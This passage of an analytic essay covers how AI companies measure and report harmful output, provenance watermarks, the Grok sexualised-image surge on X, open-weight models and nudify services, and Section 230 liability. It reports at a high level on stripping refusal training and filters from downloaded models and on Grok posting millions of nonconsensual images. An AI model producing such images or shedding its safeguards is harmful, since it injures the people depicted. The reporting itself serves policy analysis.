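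The formula also doesn't account for how many people see a response. A generated picture counts once, even if its maker posts it and a million people see it. Some harm builds up over a conversation without appearing in any one answer, so companies may need to sample conversations or users as well. The choice of unit makes a large difference to the result. In OpenAI's estimates of suicidal planning or intent, the share of users was three times the share of messages.

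### How many responses would somebody have to read?

If 1 response in 10,000 breaks the rules, a random sample of 100,000 should contain about 10 violations. The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 (the square root of 10). About 95% of samples fall within two standard deviations of the average, so the company will usually find between 4 and 16 violations and could honestly report a rate anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 per 10,000.

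| True rate | Average number of cases in a sample of 100,000 | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 80 to 120 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 4 to 16 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0 to 3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | Usually 0 |

With a sample of 100,000 responses, a company could easily miss a 50% rise in a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one half-year to the next. To estimate that rate to within 10% either way, it would need about 3.8 million responses. At a minute per response, one reviewer would need most of a working year to check 100,000, and more than 30 reviewers would need the same time to check 3.8 million.

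A company can get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by reading a larger share of the responses that a classifier marks as suspicious. Suppose the classifier marks 1% of the 10 million responses in the example, including 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Reviewers read 20,000 of the marked responses and 80,000 of the others, then scale up the results for each group separately. They still read 100,000 in all, but the margin of error on the total falls from about 620 to about 330. Most of the remaining error comes from estimating the 200 harmful responses that the classifier missed, so reviewers can't skip the unmarked ones.

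Sampling doesn't work for the rarest harms. If reviewers find no cases in 100,000 responses, the true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, but a service that gives a billion responses a day could still be giving nearly 30,000 harmful ones. For child abuse images or help with weapons, a company has to count the cases it finds and admit that it doesn't know how many it missed.

Sampling also intrudes on users' privacy, because reviewers have to read many thousands of conversations that nobody had any reason to suspect. A model could screen them first and pass on only the doubtful ones. But when harmful responses are this rare, most of its flags could be wrong, so people would have to check them before the company published anything. They would also need to read some of the unflagged responses to see what the model missed.

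### What AI companies publish now

Anthropic (2025) opened its Transparency Hub in February 2025 with figures for banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, reports to NCMEC and government requests for data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests and child safety and links to separate European reports, but gives no worldwide total for bans or appeals. Neither page gives a prevalence figure for harmful responses.

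The count of government requests for user data carries over from social media almost unchanged. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, requests to OpenAI for non-content data rose from 224 to 620, and requests for content such as messages rose from 75 to 146. These counts leave out referrals that a company makes to the police without being asked, which a report should list separately. OpenAI's page gives no number for its own referrals, though they far outnumber governments' emergency requests.

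NCMEC publishes a measure of report quality that a company might not volunteer. In its report for 2025, NCMEC named 12 companies that had each sent at least 100 reports, more than half of which lacked enough information to work out where the offence took place. The list includes xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and three other AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies and the image-generation company Invoke AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it. NCMEC added that xAI's reports had improved significantly in early 2026.

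US law doesn't dictate what companies' reports to NCMEC contain, as The Washington Times (2026) explains, and reports without a location or a suspect can be nearly useless. NCMEC already separates reports with enough information for the police to act on from the rest. AI companies could publish the share of their reports that meet this standard beside their totals, which would give them a reason to improve their reports as well as send more.

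### Does OpenAI's rising total mean more abuse?

OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026. The earlier figures in the table come from OpenAI's child safety report for early 2025 and from a letter that Park (2024), then OpenAI's head of policy for the US and Canada, wrote to two US senators. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Period | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
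|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

In the first year, reports rose 79-fold but pieces of content rose only 23-fold. The average report contained much less content, so counting reports exaggerates the change. Both columns also contain repeats. OpenAI says it may report the same user or file more than once, and it counts supplemental reports, which add information about particularly serious cases.

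User growth alone can't explain a 23-fold rise either. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and about 800 million in October 2025, an eightfold increase over a longer period. Some of the rest probably came from changes at OpenAI. Park described how the company detected and reported abuse material that people tried to upload to its image tools. By September 2025, OpenAI was reporting requests for such material as well as uploads. It had released its video generator, Sora, in December 2024, which gave people another way to try to make such material. Abuse per user may also have increased, but the total is poor evidence of that.

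The 69% rise in reports in the second year is small enough to have many explanations. The number of reports depends on how many people use the service, how often they attempt abuse, what share of attempts the company detects, and how many reports it files for each one it detects. If the number of users and the share detected each grew by 30%, reports would rise by 69% (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69) without any change in how people behaved. A real increase in abuse could produce the same total.

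The number of pieces of content Anthropic reported to NCMEC rose sharply when it described a change in its detection methods. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) mentioned only hash matching and counted 613 pieces in the first half of 2025. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) also mentioned classifiers and counted 5,005 in the second half. Better detection probably explains much of the rise, although Claude was also gaining users. Anthropic's figure for the first half of 2026, 15,079, isn't directly comparable because it counts reports rather than pieces of content.

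A company could separate better detection from more abuse by running last year's tools on a random sample of this year's uploads. If the old tools would have led to only 80,000 of OpenAI's 126,597 reports, better detection would explain most of the increase. OpenAI's new classifier gives it a good opportunity to do this. If it keeps the old one running for a few months, readers can compare the next totals with earlier ones.

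Without that information, readers may assume that the company with the highest total is the most dangerous, when it may just be searching more thoroughly than the others. Pfefferkorn noticed this effect in the misread Amazon count, which made Amazon's AI products look far more likely than OpenAI's to generate abuse images.

### European forms for hosted content

The EU's Digital Services Act requires services that carry other people's information to report on their moderation, using standard templates. The largest services have further duties. Whether ChatGPT counts as one of them is a separate legal question.

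OpenAI's first report under the Act covered 17 February to 31 December 2024. OpenAI listed the measures it could take, such as closing an account, disabling the link to a shared conversation, blocking a search result, keeping a customised version of ChatGPT out of its store, and removing a forum post. A Facebook moderator would recognise most of these. The list doesn't include refusals, which are the main way ChatGPT avoids producing harmful content.

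According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the next report covered ChatGPT, its search feature, customised versions of ChatGPT, a forum for developers and the first version of Sora. The list omits the service other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their apps. The letter defines moderation measures partly as actions that affect the "availability, visibility, or accessibility of information". A refusal hardly fits this definition, because it produces no information that could be hidden or deleted.

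Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only "some aspects" of Claude.ai. Anthropic says the template is "not always suitable" for such a service. It describes Claude's training as relevant to safety but outside the report's scope, so the figures omit one of the main protections. The figures include web addresses that Anthropic's search provider blocked at Anthropic's direction, because search results are third-party content, which the form was designed to cover. OpenAI's report covers a full year and different features, so comparing the two companies' totals would make little sense.

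Readers can also misunderstand what the forms do include. OpenAI files warnings under "Suspension", so a reader could easily think that someone who was warned had lost access to the service. One item can lead to several actions, such as a removal and a ban, and the report counts each of them. OpenAI sorts complaints by the category the complainant chose, even if its reviewers later decided that a different rule applied.

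To report how long it takes to handle complaints, OpenAI calculates the median time for each subcategory, then publishes the median of those medians without weighting them by the number of complaints. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 complaints with a median of 1 hour, another has 3 with a median of 50 hours, and a third has 2 with a median of 100 hours. The published figure would be 50 hours, even though OpenAI handled about half of the complaints within an hour. OpenAI discloses this method, but people who see only the spreadsheet may not know that.

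The 2024 report also has a section on accuracy and the "possible rate of error", where OpenAI explains how it trains and checks its reviewers. It says that a new version of its moderation model scored 42% better on an internal test that combines precision with the share of violations found. That improvement doesn't show how many Europeans OpenAI wrongly banned, or how many of their shared conversations it wrongly blocked. To show that, OpenAI would have to recheck a random sample of its decisions and publish the share that were wrong.

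The Act's template would suit chatbots better if it had separate entries for refusals, warnings and harmful responses that reached users. Currently, an AI company can fill it in correctly and still leave out most of what people want to know about a chatbot.

### Tests before release

AI companies also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release and what they found. OpenAI (2025) lists these cards separately from its reports on enforcement and on threat actors. Companies publish system cards much more often than figures on real use. OpenAI's *Safety*, a list of the company's safety posts, includes an update for two GPT-6 models on 7 October 2026 and a system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

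An AI company can test a model before release and report the results in a system card. Social media platforms have no close equivalent, since they can't test their users before letting them post. If the company gives two models the same test questions, it can compare how safely they answer without changes in the mix of users affecting the results. It can also ask about harms too rare to appear in a sample of real traffic. But the company chooses the questions, so the results don't show how often people will ask something similar or what they will try after a refusal.

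Suppose a system card reports that a model gave a harmful answer to 1% of harmful test questions. At that rate, the 5,000 harmful requests in the earlier example should have produced about 50 harmful answers, but they produced 1,000. The difference would suggest that users had found methods the testers hadn't tried, perhaps spreading a request over several messages. If the real number were below 50, the test questions may have been harder than what most people ask. Either result would help the company improve its tests. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they have the test results but no figures on how often harmful requests succeed in real use.

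### OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report

OpenAI's Community Safety Report could fill part of this gap. According to Rijo, the first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, and new editions will follow every six months. OpenAI says the report will explain how the company's systems detect, investigate and respond to violence and other "community safety issues", describe policy changes, and include anonymised examples and "relevant data".

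The schedule is an improvement, because regular reports make it harder to publish a number only when it is flattering. But OpenAI hasn't said which numbers it will include. It has promised "meaningful findings", which leaves it free to decide which findings are meaningful. Rijo points out that it didn't commit to publishing referrals by country, bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ended automatically, or error rates for the system that estimates users' ages.

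The most useful figures an AI company could publish are the numbers of accounts at each stage, from automated flags through human review and bans to police referrals. If software flagged 100,000 accounts and reviewers looked at 2,000, readers would want to know why the other 98,000 weren't reviewed. If reviewers looked at all 100,000, readers would mainly want to know how they chose the few they referred. The published figure of more than 200 referrals in a quarter could have come from either process.

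OpenAI should also give the same numbers for 2025 and early 2026. It loosened its criteria for police referrals around the time of the Tumbler Ridge attack, and a report that covers only July 2026 onward can't show what difference that made. The anonymised examples will be more informative if OpenAI picks some at random, including cases that reviewers dismissed, because examples chosen for going well would show only the system's successes.

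### What to publish and what to keep back

Outside researchers mostly ask for fairly modest disclosures. Pfefferkorn wants reports to NCMEC to specify what part AI played, and OpenAI could already do this for its own total by separating known files, new files and text requests. François and colleagues want developers of child abuse classifiers to publish the classifiers' error rates. Neither request would require a company to hand over anybody's conversations.

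Companies have some good reasons for withholding information. OpenAI keeps details of its child abuse detection secure and limits them to trained experts. Secrecy makes sense for the exact score at which a classifier flags someone, since an abuser could use it to test how much he can do without being flagged. The case for withholding the number of people flagged, or the share of flags that were wrong, is much weaker. Privacy is also a good reason to protect individual cases, but a national total rarely identifies anyone. If Iceland had a single referral, the company could combine its total with those of other small countries.

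OpenAI warns in its European cover letter that figures may be hard to compare across services and periods, and Anthropic has complained of "diverse documentation requirements" from many schemes. Both problems are reasons to agree on a few common measures and explain the methods behind them. A company with enough staff to write a system card every few weeks can probably also estimate prevalence twice a year.

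Embarrassment is one reason AI companies don't publish how often their models' responses break their rules, though they seldom mention it. The first company to announce a rate of 1 in 10,000 would see that number in headlines, while a rival that had never measured its own rate could stay silent. Meta can publish such figures for Facebook partly because it has done so for years. A regulator could remove the disadvantage of going first by requiring every large AI company to publish on the same day. It could also let an independent auditor see the thresholds and draw the sample, so that no company chose which of its own answers to count.

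## What can be done once the content or the model has left the company?

When the man posts the fake nude of his colleague to Facebook, it becomes an upload like any other. The company whose tool made it can't delete it there, and that company's transparency report doesn't show how many people saw it. Some developers also release the model itself, so anyone can make such pictures on a home computer. Either way, the company has lost most of its control, and much of the work falls to platforms, victims, websites and app stores.

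### A signed record and a hidden mark

Facebook could label or trace the picture more easily if the file showed where it came from. A generator can add provenance data in two main ways, and can use both on the same picture.

One is to attach a signed record. The best-known standard is C2PA, which takes its name from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind it. It works roughly like this:

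1. The generator writes a record that names the tool and notes that AI made the picture.
2. It adds a cryptographic hash, which ties the record to that exact picture.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that belongs to the tool's maker.
4. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed entry.
5. A platform checks the signatures and the hash. The check fails if somebody changed the picture or the record without signing the change.

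A successful check proves who signed the record and that the picture hasn't changed since, but not that the record is true, so the platform also has to decide whose signatures to trust. The record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot is a new file without it, and an app may discard attached data when it re-saves a picture.

The other way is to put a watermark in the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID makes tiny changes to a picture's pixels that people can't see but a detector can recognise. The pattern can survive a screenshot, ordinary compression or light cropping. For text, SynthID uses a secret key to make some plausible next words slightly more likely, and the detector checks whether those words appear more often than they would by chance. This requires a fairly long passage with some freedom of wording, because a one-line answer naming the capital of France can be worded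 in very few ways. Heavy editing, translation or redrawing by another model can weaken the watermark. The detector also gives only a statistical estimate, so it is sometimes wrong.

### How much a label helps

Provenance data shows where a file came from, not whether it is harmful. A cartoon fox and a fake nude from the same generator have the same mark, and a photograph of real abuse could have a valid record from a camera. Missing provenance data shows very little, because somebody may have removed it or the tool may never have added any. A "nudify" service, for example, has little reason to mark its pictures.

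A label may be enough for viewers of a fake news photograph. It helps the colleague much less, because a labelled fake can still humiliate her. It would help her more if Facebook used the mark to contact the generator's maker, which may still have the man's account, the original photograph and his instruction. But the public record shouldn't name him, because a system that publicly named users would also expose a dissident who drew a cartoon of the president.

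Labels also depend on several companies, so a platform can't fix labelling alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the AI pictures on a platform come from tools that mark them, half of those marks survive until upload, and the platform reads and displays 80% of the surviving marks. The platform would label 28% of its AI pictures (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8). Even if it read and displayed every surviving mark, it would label only 35%.

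Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds explicitly described how they handled AI-generated content, and the rest relied on their general rules. Most of the explicit policies applied existing content rules to AI material or dealt with disclosure. Some platforms also restricted particular uses of AI, limited who could earn money from AI content, put safeguards on their own AI tools, or helped users learn about AI content and control how much they saw. The study examined written policies, so it can't show how often platforms label AI content.

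The law is moving faster on marking content than on displaying the marks. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, providers of generative AI systems that were on the EU market before August have had to mark their output in a machine-readable form since 2 December 2026. Providers that fail to do so can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. China's rules go further and also cover labelling when people distribute the content in public online spaces, as Gao and colleagues explain.

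### Getting one picture taken down

Victims can use hash matching without sending anyone the picture. StopNCII.org offers this for adults, and NCMEC's Take It Down offers it for images of people under 18. If the colleague has a copy of the fake nude, she selects it on her phone, and software computes the hash there. The service passes only the hash to participating platforms, which can block matching uploads.

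But the colleague needs a copy, so she can't block a picture she has only heard about. Platforms outside the scheme won't check for it, and a cropped or mirrored version may not match. If the man generates another picture, she has to start again. A platform should also review the first match before blocking every copy, because the service never receives the picture and somebody could submit the hash of an embarrassing but lawful photograph of a politician.

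In the US, the Take It Down Act, which shares its name with NCMEC's service, gives her a right to removal. Its criminal ban on knowingly publishing nonconsensual intimate images took effect on signing, on 19 May 2025, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to offer a clear way to request removal, and to remove such an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2026), enforces these removal requirements and can seek $53,088 for each violation. The Act covers digital forgeries as well as real photographs.

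A valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a short good-faith statement that the person didn't consent, and contact details. A cropped or mirrored copy isn't strictly "identical", so the removal requirement may not cover it. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* encourages platforms to hash what they remove so that it can't reappear, and to share the hashes with NCMEC or StopNCII.

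The Act may also lead platforms to remove too much. According to JD Supra's *Abusive Images Are Posted on an Online Platform*, it protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. A platform with two days to decide therefore risks a large penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up, but none under the Act if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Someone who wants to suppress a lawful picture could exploit that.

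A private image generator doesn't clearly fall under the removal rules, which apply to services that mainly provide a forum for users' content or that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. Still, the FTC prepared a warning letter, dated 20 May 2026, for "nudify" services that its staff had reason to believe were covered and lacked a removal process. Such a process would help a woman whose picture a service displays, but it wouldn't stop another customer from uploading her photograph.

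Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) report in *Targeted and Ignored* that the EU has no fixed deadline for removal, whereas the UK now also requires it within 48 hours. They searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, to deepfake pornography. That count includes old search results and requests on forums. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were actually online. Another 22 members appeared on pages that put a link to a "nudify" tool beside their biography or portrait. These pages encourage visitors to make a fake image but may not contain one, so a victim may have nothing to hash.

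### Grok on X

In the winter of 2025–26, Elon Musk's company xAI ran both the chatbot Grok, which generated images, and X, the platform where Grok posted them. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. X introduced the editing feature on 29 December, according to an Independent story carried by Newswav. Two days later Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply.

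Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. For The New York Times, they used one AI model to look for women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether each image was sexual, and journalists checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

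The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and estimated from this that there were about 3 million in total. CCDH's estimate is higher partly because it included images of men and children.

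CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which gives an estimate of just over 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone could put the true figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates this finding as at least 23,000 CSAM images. The figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and CCDH's definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

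The big counts don't measure how many people had consented either. CCDH didn't examine the original photographs or the prompts, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Better evidence on consent comes from a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who read about 500 posts in which people prompted Grok. The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. That sample is small and may not be representative. The detection company Copyleaks estimated a much lower rate, about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute, according to Indicator, a publication on digital deception. But Copyleaks called its estimate conservative and based it only on images it observed on 31 December, when the surge had barely begun.

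On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, X announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Charging for the feature may have reduced the abuse, and it gives the company a payment record for each abuser, but the company also earns money from the people who remain.

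X could find these pictures without a watermark or a tip from another company, because it had the original photographs, the instructions, the results and the replies, including women's demands that it delete pictures of them. It could have stopped the feature on the first day. Removal on request would have been a poor substitute. At an average of nearly half a million images a day, Grok could post almost a million in the 48 hours that US law now allows for removing one.

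Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. X had also published three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act without assessing Grok, even though Grok was part of the service. A platform that chooses which features to assess can leave out the most dangerous one. One of the reports rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

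Britain, India, Malaysia and the US had all begun investigations by late January. Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026 that the European Commission's investigation was still undecided, 11 months after the surge. The Commission has fined X €120 million under the same law, but that fine followed an earlier investigation of matters such as X's blue checkmarks, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government.

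Fixing Grok's account wouldn't remove all such material from X. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that the problem goes well beyond Grok and complains that X blocked AlgorithmWatch, the campaign group Marsh works for, from researching it. X still needs ordinary platform methods to deal with images made with other tools.

### After someone downloads the model

xAI can change the version of Grok that everyone uses, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies on other people's computers. Requests to those copies don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer has no account to ban and no queue to review. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) explains that no central authority can restrict a model once someone has downloaded it.

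| Safeguard | What happens after the download |
|---|---|
| Input and output filters | The user can delete them or never install them |
| Monitoring, human review and bans | They stop, unless another company hosts the model |
| Refusal training | It remains until someone trains it away |
| Cleaned training data | Its effect remains, but further training can add what was missing |
| Watermarking | The user may be able to switch it off if it is a separate step |

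Removing a filter can require only a small change to the program's code. Removing refusal training takes more work, but one skilled person can do it and share the resulting model with thousands of others. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that such uncensored models are widely available.

Cleaning the training data lasts longer. If a model has never learned to produce sexual images, a user has to teach it, which is harder than getting it to stop refusing. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research in which carefully choosing the training data made models harder to tamper with later. But they also describe LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), a cheap way to teach an image model something new. It trains a small set of extra layers on a few pictures and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. People use LoRA for painting styles and cartoon characters, and offenders can use it to make images of a particular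 child.

A developer that wants to make this harder could leave all sexual images out of the training data, not only the illegal ones. The model would be worse at some lawful work, such as medical illustration or adult art. This tradeoff seems reasonable for a general image model that anyone can download, because the developer can't correct mistakes in copies people already have. Leaving these images out of new training data doesn't change older models, such as the versions of Stable Diffusion trained on LAION-5B, which people can keep using.

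The developer can still decide when to release a model's weights. It could first offer the model only through its own service, see how people misuse it, and strengthen the safeguards before publishing the weights. That would at least show how determined users get around the model's refusals while the developer can still change those refusals.

### Sites that host models

People usually get these models from websites, which can have moderators. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, studied Hugging Face, GitHub (a software site) and Civitai (a site for image models). Users upload models to these sites much as they upload videos to YouTube.

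In their opening case, from 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an existing language model on over 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He let the model, GPT-4chan, post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered it. Three days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let visitors try it in a browser or deploy it with one click. Staff eventually blocked all access to the model.

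One user objected that "a model is a tool", a point Gorwa and Veale take seriously. A model can contain content, because it may reproduce pictures or text from its training data. It is also a tool that one person might use to study hate speech and another to produce it. Removing a hateful post takes down only that post, whereas blocking GPT-4chan also stopped researchers from using it to build better hate speech detectors. But leaving the model up could have led to far more hateful posts than any single user would write.

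Some models have a much clearer purpose than others. A LoRA file that produces one actress's face, with nude sample pictures on its page, is close to being harmful content, while a general image model is more like a camera, a tool with many uses. A host can learn a lot about a model's purpose from its name, description, sample pictures and training images, without predicting everything users might do with it.

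Gorwa and Veale describe several methods that hosts had begun to use:

- **Licences** forbid certain uses. They give the host a reason to remove a model that breaks the terms, but it can't see whether someone obeys them at home.
- **Access restrictions** make people log in, accept conditions or get approval before a download. This deters casual users and leaves a record, though anyone who gets the file can pass it on.
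- **Automated moderation** checks what users upload. A host could use hashes to recognise an exact copy of a banned model, but a little more training would change the file and its cryptographic hash.
- **Open policy development** lets users comment as the host writes its rules, which may help with dual-use tools that the host's own staff don't understand well.

A host could also run a suspicious model and check its output. For most harms, the output would be better evidence than the model's description, but testing whether a model can produce child abuse images could itself be a crime, as it is for AI developers.

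Gorwa and Veale concluded that model marketplaces fell into a gap between the laws on platforms and the laws on AI. The EU has since closed part of that gap. According to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, amendments to the AI Act agreed in July 2026 treat anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, as the developer of a new system and hold them responsible for it. This seems fairer than blaming the original developer for every misuse, which AlgorithmWatch warned would hurt open research and favour the largest companies. But authorities first have to find the person who modified the model, who may have uploaded it under a false name from another continent.

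### Apps built on another company's model

Many developers pay to send requests to a model that its maker still runs, instead of training or downloading one. The maker can filter every request and answer, retrain the model, or cut off the developer, but it usually can't see who the developer's individual users are.

Suppose an app has 100,000 users, of whom 20 try to make fake nudes. If all the requests arrive under the app's single key, the model's maker can see that the app is a source of abuse but not which users are responsible. Revoking the key would cut off 99,980 innocent users. If the app attaches a stable ID to each user's requests, the maker can identify the 20 accounts and ask the developer to close them. This is why Anthropic advises developers to store IDs.

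User IDs help only if the developer is honest. An abuser can write his own app and invent a new user ID for every request, so the model's maker also has to compare requests and judge the app as a whole. Someone banned from one app can also move to another built on the same model, where he will have a different ID.

Model makers therefore pass some duties on through their terms. They can require a developer to enforce the same ban on sexual images of real people, handle complaints and add checks that suit its users. The developer is often better informed for this work because it may know that its users are schoolchildren, while the maker sees only text and pictures. It still makes sense for the maker to keep its own filters on for the worst harms, because a two-person start-up may have no moderators.

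A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for customers can put filters around the model and close accounts, even though the model's original developer can't.

### The companies around a "nudify" site

A company that wants to sell a "nudify" service won't moderate it, so governments have begun to ban such services and put pressure on the companies the services rely on. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that make CSAM. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

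Köver explains that the ban also covers general image generators and chatbots unless they have adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. It is still unclear how good the safeguards have to be, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) checked the ten most-visited "nudify" websites on the morning the ban took effect and found nine still accessible in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. According to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026), the only one that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. One day is too early to judge the ban, although companies had known since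 July that it was coming.

The sites mostly relied on a checkbox or pop-up in which users confirmed that they had consent. To test their safeguards without exploiting a real woman, Mantzarlis used a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. No site rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test doesn't prove that the sites would break the law, because the person in the picture didn't exist. A site could in theory recognise real people and refuse to undress them, but nothing in the test suggests that these sites do. Mantzarlis proposes that regulators either get full access to how the sites process uploads or set up a legal way to test them with real photographs that people donate.

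The sites still need other companies. Mantzarlis found that they relied on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta had carried ads for the platform behind one of them. At least two sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba can't switch off copies that other people run, but a cloud company or web host can stop serving the sites.

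The Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop "nudify" apps from spreading through their services. Shultz and colleagues want legal duties for app stores, payment firms, web hosts and the companies that register web addresses. They also want search engines to drop all results for a site once the authorities have seized it. Austria's Green party (Grüne, 2026) has criticised Google, Visa and Mastercard, and complained that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban.

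Pressure of this kind has worked at least once. MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. Gao and colleagues report that it shut down in May 2025 after losing a critical service provider. A smaller site might have found another provider. MrDeepFakes users may also have moved to other sites, so the closure doesn't show that the total amount of abuse fell.

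Payment firms and web hosts are also crude moderators, because they can cut off a whole business but can't remove a single picture. If they drop a lawful adult site by mistake, it may have no useful way to appeal. The case for using them is strongest against services like the ones Mantzarlis tested, which advertise that they undress people in uploaded photographs. It is much weaker against a general model host with a few bad uploads, and such a host should first get a chance to remove them.

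## Who answers for harmful output?

The woman in the fake nude may want compensation as well as the picture's removal. She can sue the man who made it, but she has to find him first, and he may not have the money to pay her. US law makes it much harder for her to sue Facebook for hosting the picture, but the company whose tool generated it probably can't count on the same protection.

### How moderating became legally safe

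In 1995, a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its forums, so a service that never removed anything would have been safer. Congress changed this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that courts can't treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. The law also protects services that remove material in good faith. Facebook can therefore delete one fake nude and miss another without becoming liable as the publisher of the second, although the Take It Down Act now penalises it for ignoring a valid removal request.

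The EU protects hosts less than the US does. Under the Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content stored by a user until it knows about the content, and then it must act quickly to stay protected. A well-founded complaint can therefore end the protection in the EU, but it usually doesn't in the US.

Both laws concern other people's content. In the US, a service loses its legal protection for content it helped to create or develop, and many courts ask whether it "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. In a housing discrimination case, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that Roommates.com was protected for an open text box in which people described the flatmate they wanted, but not for a search system designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and whether someone had children. Another appeals court protected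 Google when a search result wrongly suggested that a man had been involved in a child indecency case. Google's software had removed spaces and changed the font, but the words came from someone else.

### Is a chatbot more like an author or a search engine?

Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks the law doesn't cover content that ChatGPT creates. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes Cox and the law professor Jess Miers, who argues that a chatbot's answers express its developers' editorial choices, so the developers at least partly create those answers.

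The opposing argument is that a model does nothing until a user prompts it and builds its answers from text other people wrote. Two federal trial courts have protected search engines from defamation claims over their automatic suggestions, and a language model also predicts likely words. The Congressional Research Service cites scholars who place AI products on a spectrum from search engines, which Section 230 is more likely to cover, to "creative" engines, which it is less likely to cover. A chatbot that quotes a newspaper accurately is close to a search engine. The comparison fails if the chatbot invents a criminal conviction, because nobody else made the accusation.

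One could also treat the chatbot itself as the speaker. The law professor Eugene Volokh objected in 2023 that full immunity would then leave a libelled person with nobody to sue.

Some people accept that Section 230 probably doesn't cover generated content but think it should. ITIF's *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023) urged Congress to extend the law's protection so that large numbers of lawsuits wouldn't stifle innovation. The same year, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230 altogether. Reason opposes a blanket exclusion because users sometimes trick a model into breaking its rules. Miers agrees that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately got round its reasonable safeguards.

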